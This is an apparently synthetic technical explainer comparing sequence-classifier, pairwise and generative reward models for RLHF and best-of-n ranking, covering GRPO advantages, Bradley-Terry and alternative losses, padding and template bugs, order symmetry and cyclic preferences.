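# Sequence-classifier and generative reward models: choosing one for RLHF and for ranking responses

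## What reward models do and the three designs

A reward model is a machine-learning model that judges a language model's responses in place of a human. Developers use reward models to train a language model by reinforcement learning, with the judgments as the reward, and to pick the best of several responses to one prompt. Most reward models are language models adapted to output a judgment. A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. There are three main designs. A *sequence-classifier reward model* gives one response a number. A *pairwise preference model* reads two responses together and outputs the probability that the first is better. A *generative judge* writes its judgment as text, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning.

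### The RLHF loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training models towards goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down, such as giving a helpful answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model, now called the *policy*, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

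Most later work starts from OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early system described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs, with four to nine responses in each ranking. Each ranking yields *preference pairs*, which consist of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Four responses give six pairs, and nine give 36. The labels are noisy, since labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

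OpenAI trained its reward model to give the preferred response of each pair the higher number. The policy then answered fresh prompts, and for each answer it received this reward:

reward-model score − β · log(probability of the response under the policy ÷ its probability under the starting model)

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. On average, the penalty grows as the policy moves away from its starting model, and β sets the penalty's weight. OpenAI included it to limit over-optimization, where the reward model's score keeps rising while an independent measure of quality falls.

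Some training runs omit the penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does so for mathematical problems, but it checks answers with a fixed rule instead of a learned reward model, so it is weak evidence for omitting the penalty when a learned model supplies the reward.

### PPO, GRPO and why they need one number per response

Whether a reward of 1.3 is good depends on what the policy usually earns on that prompt. It marks a poor response if the policy usually earns 2 and a good one if it usually earns 0. Reinforcement learning algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from the reward to get the *advantage*. They make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

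PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm OpenAI used, clips each update to remove the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio. It takes its baseline from a second network, the value model, which learns during training to predict the reward from the text so far. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it uses a lot of memory. It is also awkward to train because it must make a prediction at every token, while the reward model usually gives a score only at the end of a response.

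*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which does without the value model. For each prompt the policy samples a *group* of G responses, the reward model scores all of them, and the group's own mean serves as the baseline:

advantage of response i = (reward of response i − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four responses in a group receive rewards of 2.1, 1.3, 0.9 and −0.3. The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the advantages are +1.27, +0.35, −0.12 and −1.50. Every token of a response receives that response's advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but adds the KL penalty directly to the training loss, whereas PPO subtracts it from the reward. The DeepSeekMath run sampled 64 responses per question.

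*OR Else* (2026) puts a small constant in the formula to prevent division by zero when the scores are tied or nearly so. If the scores are exactly tied, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to that training step. The advantages also depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of the squared deviations above by three instead of four raises the standard deviation to 1.0 and lowers the top advantage to 1.10.

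The formula requires a number for each response in the group, with all the numbers on one scale. A sequence classifier produces these numbers. A verdict such as "A is better than B" contains no reward to put into the formula, so a developer who wants to train on such verdicts must first convert them. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *IRPM* that the usual conversion compares all pairs, so the number of judgments grows with the square of the group size. A group of 64 responses requires 2,016 comparisons, compared with 64 scores from a classifier.

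### Two axes: what the model reads and how it answers

The literature uses many overlapping names for reward models, so it is easier to classify them by how many responses they take as input at once and what form their output takes.

An ordinary language model ends in an output layer that turns its internal state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To build a sequence classifier, a developer replaces that layer with a *linear head*, which computes a single number as a weighted sum of the internal state. In the usual implementation, as Lambert describes it, the head reads the state at the last token of the response, after the model has processed the whole text. OpenAI built the InstructGPT reward model this way from a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, following work from 2019 and 2020 on text style and summarization.

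A model with a linear head can take more than one response as input. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-Blender*, wanted to choose among the outputs of eleven open models. They argued that the differences were often too subtle for separate scoring, and noted that even humans find it hard to gauge quality without a direct comparison. Their PairRanker places the prompt and both candidates in one sequence, scores each candidate in the presence of the other, and outputs the difference between the scores. Applying the logistic function to such a difference gives the probability that one candidate is preferred to the other. This design is the pairwise preference model.

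A generative judge keeps its output layer and answers in tokens. Anthropic used this approach early on to produce training labels. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) used an *answer-only judge*, a language model that received a question, two responses and a principle for choosing between them, formatted as a multiple-choice question. The researchers then read off the probability of each option. The earlier *Constitutional AI* (2022) also tried a *reasoning judge*, which was prompted to think step by step before choosing. The written reasoning generally stated which option was better, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 100 percent. The final system behaved better when the researchers clamped these probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent.

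These judges supplied labels for another model, which scored single responses. Anthropic called that second model a "preference model", but in the terms used here it is a sequence classifier, so readers can't rely on a model's name to identify its design.

A generative reward model can judge a single response or compare two, but the most common confusion is to take "generative" to mean "pairwise". Many well-known judge prompts present two responses. The 2023 prompt of the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, for example, asks for a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or tie. Other judges read only one response. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a judge that reads one solution to a problem, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and they used the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. A second version writes out a check of the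 solution before it answers. The judge of Song and colleagues also reads one response, writes a critique and then gives a score from 0 to 10.

*Pointwise* (judging one response by itself) and *pairwise* (judging two against each other) can describe either the input or the training loss, and the two need not match. The InstructGPT reward model reads one response at a time, so its input is pointwise, but its loss is pairwise because it compares the scores of two responses. Some models are hard to classify. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built a judge that can read any number of responses together and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10. They call it pointwise because every response gets its own score. They also list a hybrid, "semi-scalar", that writes a critique and returns a separate scalar.

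### One prompt through each design

Consider the prompt "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Mount Everest?" and two responses:

- Response A: "At about 70 °C, because the air pressure there is only a third of that at sea level."
- Response B: "At 100 °C, as it does everywhere."

The table shows where each design falls on the two axes and gives an invented example of its raw output.

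| How the model answers | Reads one response at a time | Reads both responses together |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head | **Sequence classifier.** A: 3.1. B: −1.4 | **Pairwise preference model.** 0.97 |
| Single token | **Answer-only judge, pointwise input.** Asked whether the answer is correct. A: "Yes" (probability of "Yes" 0.94). B: "No" (probability of "Yes" 0.08) | **Answer-only judge, pairwise input.** "A" |
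| Reasoning, then a verdict or score | **Reasoning judge, pointwise input.** A: "Low pressure at the summit lowers the boiling point to roughly 70 °C. The response is right and gives the cause. Score: 9." B: "The response ignores air pressure and is wrong. Score: 1." | **Reasoning judge, pairwise input.** "Response A accounts for the lower air pressure. Response B gives the sea-level value. Verdict: A." |

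The classifier's score of 3.1 is on a scale with no unit and no natural zero. Developers usually train such classifiers under the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of a labeler preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Here the difference is 4.5, which corresponds to a 99% chance that a labeler prefers A. Adding 10 to both scores would not change that probability. OpenAI shifted its reward model's outputs before reinforcement learning so that the labelers' demonstrations scored zero on average.

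The pairwise model's 0.97 describes only how the two responses compare, so two bad responses could get the same score if one were worse than the other. Reversing the order of the responses should give 0.03, but Jiang and colleagues warned that the two orders can produce inconsistent results, and they shuffled the order in training to reduce the problem. A tendency to favour a response because of its position in the prompt is called *position bias*, and pairwise generative judges can have it too.

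Before the judge outputs the letter "A" shown in the table, it computes a probability for each possible token. A developer with access to those probabilities can use them as a measure of confidence. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) includes a prompt for this purpose that limits the output to a single character, with no explanation, and a companion prompt that asks for reasoning first. A reasoning judge samples its text, so a second run may produce a different score, whereas a sequence classifier normally returns the same number every time.

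Zhang and colleagues printed actual outputs for a school arithmetic problem. A man cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to one streaming service at $10 a month and two more at $10 each, with 20% off those two for taking both. The solution under review overlooked the word "each", priced the pair at $8 instead of $16, and gave the saving as $42 instead of $34. The sequence classifier scored this wrong solution 0.999 out of 1. The reasoning judge found the faulty step and wrote "No", and its probability of "Yes", averaged over many sampled checks, was 0.0015. In a harder example, also with a wrong solution, the classifier gave 0.827 and the judge 0.438, so the judge was only narrowly right. The researchers picked both cases to illustrate their method, so the cases show what the outputs look like but don't show how often each design is right.

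### Ranking responses and rewarding a policy

Picking the best response and training a policy make different demands on a reward model. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model generates n responses and the system keeps the one the reward model ranks first. The reward model scores finished responses and does not change them. Zhang and colleagues relied on this in their experiments. They had every reward model rank the same candidate solutions, so any difference in the results came from the reward model. If a reward model overrates a confident tone, the error does harm only when a confident wrong answer is among the candidates and ranks first.

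In reinforcement learning, the same error compounds. Confident responses score above the group mean, so the update makes them more probable and the next group contains more of them. After enough steps, the reward model is scoring text unlike anything in its training data, and its accuracy on the original data is no longer a good indicator of its accuracy on the new text. *DeepSeekMath* notes that an old reward model may not be sufficient for the current policy. It also tested an iterative version of GRPO that kept training the reward model on fresh samples from the policy, mixed with 10% of the older data. OpenAI's procedure could also be repeated, with new comparisons collected on the latest policy, but most of its comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

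Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order picks the same winner. GRPO also uses the distances between them. Replacing the four rewards in the earlier example, 2.1, 1.3, 0.9 and −0.3, with the ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1 keeps the same winner but lowers the third response's advantage from −0.12 to −0.45. Training then pushes the policy more strongly away from a response that the original scores treated as nearly average.

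Whether a reward model is being used for ranking or for something closer to RLHF depends on what happens after the scoring. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists data selection as a further use, in which developers score a batch of responses and fine-tune a model on the best of them. Done once, this is ranking. If the developers then repeat the process with new responses from the fine-tuned model, the model changes in response to the scores, and the reward model is subject to the same drift as in reinforcement learning.

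## Training a sequence classifier to score one response

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, by Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (March 2024), describes in detail how to train a sequence classifier, based on their rebuild of an early OpenAI system for summarizing Reddit posts. Their models are small and old, but the procedure is still standard.

### The procedure

The base model is usually one that already does the task. Huang and colleagues started from their own summarization models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The resulting reward models agreed with held-out human labels 63%, 67% and 69% of the time, respectively, so a larger base helped, but most of the gain came from the first increase in size.

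The linear head that replaces the output layer has one weight for each number in the model's internal state, plus a bias. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for inspecting reward models, gives the calculation as:

score = w · LayerNorm(h) + b

Here h is the internal state at the last token, LayerNorm is a rescaling step that the language model already contains, w is the list of weights and b is the bias. If h has 3,072 numbers, the head has only 3,073 parameters. The weights start at random values, so the first scores are meaningless.

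Developers append an end-of-response token and read the score there, because the model processes text from left to right and only its last state can reflect the whole response. The head can also compute a number at every other position, but those numbers aren't scores, because the training loss never uses them. For one summary, Huang and colleagues reported values from −7.04 to 0.24 at the ordinary tokens and a score of 0.65 at the end token.

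For each preference pair, the model uses the same weights to score the prompt with the preferred response and the prompt with the rejected response. The loss compares the two scores. Huang and colleagues trained on 92,858 pairs in a single pass, in batches of 64. Like OpenAI, they then set the bias so that the scores of human-written examples averaged zero.

### Faults that raise no error

Most implementation faults produce no error message, and the scores still look plausible.

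A classifier can read its score from the wrong token when the software processes several texts at once. The software adds filler tokens, called padding, until all the texts have the same length, and must then find the last real token of each one. An old rule counts the real tokens and goes to that position from the left, which works only if the padding is on the right. Suppose a text has five tokens and the software puts three padding tokens in front of it. The rule picks position five, which holds the second real token. If there are more padding tokens than response tokens, the rule picks a token inside the prompt, and the score can't depend on the response.

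Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many developers use to build these classifiers, replaced the rule across its models in *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models*. But one model, BioGPT, kept the old rule until June 2026. According to the library's *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification*, it returned wrong scores and a wrong loss without warning.

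This fault makes a response's score change with the other texts in the batch. Scoring a response by itself and then again next to a much longer one tests for it. Only tiny differences are normal. Huang and colleagues measured an average shift of 0.0005 between left and right padding in their largest model. In Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, the maintainers of a reward-model benchmark fed five identical copies of a text to one model and got −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57, because the underlying model processed batches incorrectly. Another model gave −1.11 five times. The maintainers still expect numerical noise to cause an error of 1 to 3% in most accuracy figures.

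Many developers use the same token for padding and for the end of a response, which Huang and colleagues advise against. Their code reads the score at the token just before the first padding token. If the end token doubles as padding, the code reads the score at the last word instead, and the summary above would score 0.24 instead of 0.65. Truncation can also remove the end token. Interconnects found a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) that cut off the end token when a text exceeded the length limit, so this fault affects only the longest responses.

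During reinforcement learning, a response cut off at the length limit has no end token, and the reward model was not trained to score such responses. Huang and colleagues gave every such response a fixed reward of −1.

A reward model may be given text in the wrong chat template, which is the set of markers that separates the user's turn from the model's. Models use different markers, so the text may be in a format that wasn't in the reward model's training data. Interconnects scored 985 pairs of responses with the right and the wrong template for one model. With the wrong template, the average score of the preferred responses fell from 3.6 to 2.7, and the gap between the preferred and rejected averages shrank from 0.16 to 0.09. Agreement with the labels changed by only one or two percentage points, so a developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss the fault. It's safer to print the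 formatted text and read it.

The standard classifier class in Transformers can output one score per category, but a reward model of the kind described here needs exactly one score. The maintainers found many public reward models with more than one output. This fault is easy to see because the model returns several numbers for each response.

Training for too many epochs, or passes through the training data, can make the classifier overfit. *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes stopping after one epoch as the usual way to avoid this. When a classifier overfits, its training accuracy keeps rising while its accuracy on held-out pairs stalls or falls.

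Rankings can cause the same problem within a single epoch. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight of the 36 pairs, so if a developer shuffles the pairs into the dataset, the model trains on it eight times. OpenAI found that its InstructGPT reward model overfitted in this way, so the company kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses. This also saves computation, because the model can score each of the nine responses once instead of making 72 separate passes.

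### The Bradley-Terry loss

The Bradley-Terry model was an established way of ranking sports teams from match results before anyone applied it to language models. It gives each competitor a positive strength p, and the probability that A beats B is A's share of the total:

P(A beats B) = p_A ÷ (p_A + p_B)

A linear head can output negative numbers, so developers write each strength as p = e^r, where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) gives:

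P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function. Training looks for the weights that make the observed labels as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product of all the label probabilities into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the search for a maximum into the search for a minimum. The loss for one pair is therefore:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

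Suppose the preferred response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives the label a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the labeler had chosen the other response, the probability would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17.

The gradient of the loss is −0.31 for the preferred score and +0.31 for the rejected score, where 0.31 is one minus the probability of the label. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the preferred score and lowers the rejected one. If the scores could move freely, a step size of 0.1 would change them to 1.231 and 0.369 and reduce the loss to 0.35. In a real model both scores come from the same weights, so an update rarely moves them by exactly equal amounts.

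The gradient shrinks as the difference grows. At a difference of 4 it is only 0.02, so training concentrates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. But it never reaches zero, so repeated passes over the same pairs keep widening the gaps between scores. Disagreement among labelers limits these gaps. If three out of four labelers prefer A, the loss is lowest at a difference of 1.10, where σ gives 0.75.

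Huang and colleagues checked this by plotting accuracy against the score difference. Accuracy rose with the difference, as it should, but did not match the probabilities the formula predicts. A single score per response also cannot represent cyclic preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The Bradley-Terry model has far fewer comparisons per item to work with in reward modeling than in a sports league. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast reward modeling with a public chatbot ranking in which 130 language models averaged more than 26,000 comparisons each. A response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison. That is too few to score it by its own results, so the network has to learn to score it from features it shares with other responses.

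### The arbitrary constant for each prompt

Adding a constant to both scores leaves the preference probability unchanged, and therefore the loss and the gradient too. The constant can also be different for every prompt. If b(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt x, then

[r(x, A) + b(x)] − [r(x, B) + b(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the training data doesn't determine b(x), which depends instead on the starting weights and on how the network generalises. A score of 1.2 on one prompt and 0.5 on another therefore doesn't show that the first response is better, because the difference may come entirely from the prompts.

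Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't affect GRPO, because all the responses in a group answer the same prompt. For example, adding 5 to the rewards 2.1, 1.3, 0.9 and −0.3 raises their mean from 1.0 to 6.0, but their distances from the mean and their standard deviation don't change, so the advantages stay the same. Best-of-n sampling also compares responses to one prompt, so the constant doesn't change which response it picks. In PPO, the value model also reads the prompt, so it can learn the constant from data. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that a term depending only on the prompt doesn't change the best policy under a KL penalty, because it gives every policy the same extra reward on that prompt.

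A fixed acceptance threshold is affected by the constant shared by all of a prompt's scores. Suppose a developer keeps every response that scores above 1.0 as training data. On a prompt with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, one response passes. On a second prompt with responses of the same quality but a constant that is lower by 2, the scores are −0.8 and −1.6, and neither passes. The filter therefore favors prompts with higher constants, as well as better responses. A developer can avoid this by comparing responses to the same prompt, for example by keeping the top quarter for each prompt.

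The fixed reward of −1 for unfinished responses has the same weakness. For one Reddit post, Huang and colleagues' largest reward model gave the human-written summary −1.66 and the starting model's summary −3.42. An unfinished summary with a reward of −1 would have scored higher than both.

Shifting all scores so that they average zero does not help, since it subtracts the same number on every prompt. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes an option, off by default, that adds the square of the sum of each pair's two scores to the loss, with a small weight such as 0.01. This pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero whether both responses are excellent or both are terrible, so it centres the scores but does not make them measure absolute quality.

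### Other losses for the same model

Some datasets record how strongly a labeler preferred one response to the other. For example, a labeler may have rated one response 5 and the other 2, but the Bradley-Terry loss ignores the size of that gap. The table shows what several losses do with this pair when the model's scores are 1.2 and 0.4. The strength of preference, m, is the rating gap of 3.

| Loss | Formula | Value | After adding 10 to both scores |
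|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Margin | −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m) | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Scaled | −m · log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Regression on ratings | (r_chosen − 5)² + (r_rejected − 2)² | 17.0 | 109.0 |
| Regression on the rating difference | (r_chosen − r_rejected − 3)² | 4.84 | 4.84 |
| Classification of single responses | −log σ(r_chosen) − log(1 − σ(r_rejected)) | 1.18 | 10.4 |

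The margin loss requires a larger score gap for a stronger preference. If the preferred response scores 0.8 higher than the rejected one, a margin of 3 raises the gradient from 0.31 under plain Bradley-Terry to 0.90, because the gap falls well short of the margin. Since training with a margin inflates the gaps, σ of the score difference no longer estimates the probability of a preference. Lambert recounts that Meta used this loss for Llama 2 and removed it for Llama 3 after the benefit diminished with scale. Hugging Face's training library still supports it.

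The scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength of the preference, so a pair with strength 3 counts as much as three copies of the same pair. If all labels had the same strength, scaling would not change which scores fit best, but adding a margin would.

When labelers rank more than two responses, a developer can train on the whole ranking. Lambert describes a loss, used for the early open model Starling, that treats a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining response. With scores of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5, the first response is chosen first with probability 0.61, and the second is chosen next with probability 0.71. Multiplying these gives the ranking a probability of 0.44. With two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

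Regression on ratings trains the model to predict the labeler's rating, so a score of 4 means a predicted rating of 4. A score threshold is then meaningful to the extent that labelers use the scale consistently across prompts.

Classification also fixes the meaning of a zero score. With labels such as correct and incorrect, zero means a 50% chance that the response is correct. In the example, the preferred response already has a probability of 0.77, so the gradient raising its score has a magnitude of only 0.23, while the gradient lowering the rejected response's score has a magnitude of 0.60, equal to that response's probability. Some mathematical reward models are trained with this loss at every token of a solution, using the correctness of the final answer as the label. A developer can also pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and use the Bradley-Terry loss. Lambert points out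 that this still produces a Bradley-Terry model, with all its properties, even though the labels come from correctness.

### Ranking does not require Bradley-Terry

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model for choosing among responses only needs to put them in the right order, a property they call order consistency. By their argument, the model doesn't need to produce accurate preference probabilities, which the Bradley-Terry loss is designed to do.

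Human labels are noisy evidence of the true order of responses. Sun and colleagues assume that labelers are more likely to choose correctly when the true difference in quality is larger. Under that assumption, they prove that a model that agrees closely enough with the labels recovers the true order in most cases. The Bradley-Terry loss is one way to get that agreement, and it differs from others in that swapping the two responses always reverses the prediction.

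Their alternative doesn't have this requirement. It splits up the pairs, labels every preferred response 1 and every rejected response 0, and trains an ordinary classifier on single responses. The classifier can order a pair wrongly only if it misclassifies at least one of the two responses, so reducing classification errors also limits ordering errors. The reward is the classifier's score before the logistic function. This score estimates how likely a response is to win a comparison. A poor response is labeled 1 if it was paired with a worse one, so a threshold on these scores is no more reliable than one on Bradley-Terry scores.

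Sun and colleagues compared the two losses in over 12,000 runs, using responses from six versions of the small open models Gemma and Llama 3. An existing reward model supplied the training labels, to which the researchers added errors, and rated the response that each new reward model picked from 500. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as label errors increased, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

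Human labels are probably noisier than that. If OpenAI's labelers each made independent errors about a common truth, their 73% agreement implies that about 16% of their labels were wrong. But the experiments are weak evidence about a fully trained classifier with human labels, because they trained small models on fixed numerical summaries of each response, and the noise followed the researchers' own formula.

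The argument also applies more directly to best-of-n than to GRPO, because a reward model could rank every group of responses perfectly and still produce the wrong advantages for GRPO.

Sun and colleagues also tried pairs whose responses answered different prompts. The constants don't cancel in such pairs, so the labels constrain them. Training on these pairs produced better reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were of similar quality. But the labels came from a reward model. If that model was trained on same-prompt pairs, its comparisons across prompts partly reflected its own arbitrary constants. Human labelers might also find it hard to compare responses to different prompts, such as a good recipe and a good proof.

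### When a pairwise loss helps

A developer who has numerical ratings can train on each rating or on the differences between ratings. Lee and colleagues studied this choice in September 2026. The two options differ only in the loss, and the finished model reads one response at a time either way, so their results do not address whether a reward model should read two responses together.

Their setting is a dataset with several rated responses for each prompt. The pointwise loss is the squared error between score and rating. The difference loss is the squared error between a score difference and a rating difference, averaged over all pairs of responses to the same prompt. They assume that the expected rating has two parts:

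expected rating = f(prompt, response) + b(prompt)

The model can represent f, which contains everything relevant to choosing a response. The second part, b, is a nuisance term that can take any value on any prompt, for example if one rater is strict and another generous.

An invented example shows the harm this term can do. Suppose a reward model can use only the length of a response, in hundreds of words. On one prompt, a generous rater gives 8 to an answer of length 3 and 7 to an answer of length 4. On another prompt, a strict rater gives 3 to an answer of length 1 and 2 to an answer of length 2. The shorter answer is better by one point on both prompts, but the best-fitting straight line through the four ratings rises by 1.8 points per hundred words because the generous rater saw the longer answers. A model trained with the pointwise loss would therefore rank both pairs the wrong way round.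 Training with the difference loss cancels the raters' generosity and strictness and gives the correct slope of −1.

Lee and colleagues prove limits on the error for each loss. The error here is the average squared mistake in predicting how far a response lies above or below the average for its prompt. When the model is one of a finite list of candidate functions, the limits are, leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor on the fractions:

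- pointwise loss: 2ε + (F² + F·R) ÷ (number of prompts) + σ² ÷ (number of responses)
- difference loss: F² ÷ (number of prompts) + (σ² + F·R) ÷ (number of responses)

F is the largest score that any candidate gives, R is the largest possible rating, and σ² here is the noise in the ratings. ε is the best candidate's squared error in matching the ratings themselves, including the nuisance term. In the example of the two raters, ε is 2.45, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. The limit for the difference loss has no ε term, and it divides F·R by the total number of responses, so with 64 responses per prompt that part of the limit is 64 times smaller. Lee and colleagues construct a case in which the pointwise loss keeps leading to worse choices with high probability, even with many prompts, while the difference loss almost always leads to the best ones.

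For linear models, which score a response as a weighted sum of its features, neither loss is always better. The difference loss still removes the nuisance term, but it can increase the variance, meaning how much the fitted weights depend on the particular sample. Suppose a feature equals 2 in 1% of responses and 1 in all the others, and the score is proportional to it. Every rating helps to estimate the constant of proportionality, but two responses differ in the feature in only about 2% of pairs, so nearly all the differences carry no information about that constant. If there is no nuisance term to remove, the difference loss discards useful data without any benefit. Lee and colleagues also give an example in which the difference loss does better, because a rare feature of the prompt makes the pointwise estimate unstable but cancels out of every difference.

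A simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses each confirmed the trade-off. Without a nuisance term, the pointwise loss led to better choices whenever the responses to a prompt could differ in the feature that mattered. When such differences were rare and the nuisance term was large enough, the difference loss led to better choices.

In a further experiment on real text, Lee and colleagues trained linear scorers on the fixed internal states of a small Llama model. They used 1,000 prompts, with up to 512 responses for each training prompt, and three existing reward models rated the responses. With 64 or more responses per prompt, the difference loss gave better selections under all three reward models. At 512 responses, it reduced the shortfall from the best available response by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% under the three models.

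Preference datasets usually have far fewer responses per prompt. InstructGPT used four to nine, well below the number at which the advantage became consistent. The proofs also use squared error for both losses, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the Bradley-Terry model's logistic loss.

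## Training a model to compare two responses

A sequence classifier learns from pairs but reads every response alone, whereas a pairwise preference model reads the two together.

### Reading both responses in one pass

Attention lets a language model's internal state at one token draw on other tokens. In a sequence classifier, it covers only the prompt and the response being scored, while in a pairwise model it also covers the competing response. Suppose two answers to a history question are identical except that one dates a treaty to 1648 and the other to 1684. A classifier has to reduce each whole answer to a single number, and the wrong date must change that number enough to affect the comparison. A pairwise model can compare the two dates directly and base its output on them, although it still has to know which date is right.

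Jiang and colleagues thought this mattered most for short responses, where a few words can make one answer much more helpful or harmful than another. Their PairRanker, which later papers call PairRM, is the standard early example. It used a small encoder, a type of language model in which every token can attend to every other token. A special marker preceded the prompt and each of the two candidates, and the head scored each candidate from the internal states at its own marker and the prompt's. The training labels came from automatic metrics that measured which candidate was closer to a reference answer, not from people. Eleven candidates form 55 pairs, but training on five pairs per prompt was enough for decent results. Of the ranking methods the researchers compared, PairRanker's choices correlated best with ChatGPT's.

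A pairwise model can work without a new output head. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) put a text and two summaries into a template that asks for "1" or "2", and trained the model's logit for one fixed token as the output.

The usual loss is −log P(chosen beats rejected), as in Bradley-Terry training, but here the model computes P from both responses together instead of from the difference between two separate scores. Because no response gets its own score, a developer can't apply a quality threshold to one response or store its score for later.

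### Making the output independent of the order

Whichever response comes first, the two probabilities should agree:

P(a over b) = 1 − P(b over a)

A Bradley-Terry classifier always meets this requirement, because swapping the responses only reverses the sign of the score difference. A pairwise model reads a different text in each order, so its two outputs can be inconsistent. For example, it might give A a probability of 0.80 when A comes first, and B a probability of 0.35 when B comes first, although consistency requires 0.20. If it gave A 0.70 when A came first and B 0.60 when B came first, whichever response came first would win. One cause is that most current language models process text from left to right, so the second response's tokens can attend to the first response, but the first response's tokens can't attend to the second.

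The simplest remedy is to vary the order of the responses in training. A developer can shuffle each pair, as Jiang and colleagues did, or include every pair in both orders. This encourages consistency but doesn't guarantee it. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the outputs of such models as still highly asymmetric after shuffling.

Running the trained model in both orders and averaging guarantees symmetry but doubles the computation. It is best to average the log-odds, log(P ÷ (1 − P)), the values before the logistic function. In the first example these are 1.39 for A and −0.62 for B. Half the difference is 1.00, which gives A a probability of 0.73. If coming first adds the same amount to the log-odds in both orders, the subtraction removes it exactly. In the second example the result is 0.55, close to a tie. A judge that returns only a verdict provides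 no log-odds to average, so *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023) recommends asking in both orders and recording a tie when the answers conflict.

The third remedy builds the symmetry into the model. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *ReinDriveGen*, needed to judge pictures of vehicles in generated driving videos. An image model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a small head reads the two lists in both orders, producing s₁₂ and s₂₁. The output is:

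P(1 over 2) = σ((s₁₂ − s₂₁) ÷ 2)

This is the same averaging, but it is part of the model during training, and only the small head has to run twice. The drawback is that the image model summarises each picture separately and the head compares only the summaries, so it can't use any detail they leave out.

The same researchers compared this model with a pointwise one that used the same frozen image model but scored each picture separately. The pairwise model chose the better picture in 95% of test pairs and the pointwise model in 91%, so comparison removed almost half the errors. The two designs were fairly well matched, but the test used images of vehicles, not text, and the labels were synthetic, since the researchers made the worse pictures by giving the video generator less guidance and adding distortions. The pointwise model's scores also had to lie between 0 and 1, so under the Bradley-Terry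 formula it could never give a preference a probability above 73%, and even a perfectly ranked pair kept a loss of at least 0.31. Neither model read two items jointly from the start, so the result is little evidence about the advantage of attention across two texts.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Pairwise models can also represent preferences that no scores can. Suppose a usually beats b, b usually beats c, and c usually beats a. No scores r can express this:

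1. If a beats b more than half the time, then r(a) > r(b), because the probability rises with the score difference and is one half when the difference is zero.
2. For the same reason, r(b) > r(c) and r(c) > r(a).
3. Together these give r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a), so r(a) would have to exceed itself.

When preferences are cyclic, a Bradley-Terry classifier's scores depend on which pairs the training dataset contains. Suppose two thirds of people prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three responses the same score. If the dataset has no comparisons between c and a, the best fit puts a 0.69 above b and b 0.69 above c. It then predicts that a beats c 80% of the time, but a actually wins only 33% of the time.

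A pairwise model has a separate output for every pair, so it can predict that two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Munos and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, the model's best output for a pair is the share of people who prefer the first response, regardless of which policy wrote the responses. With limited data, the model will be less accurate on kinds of pairs it has rarely seen.

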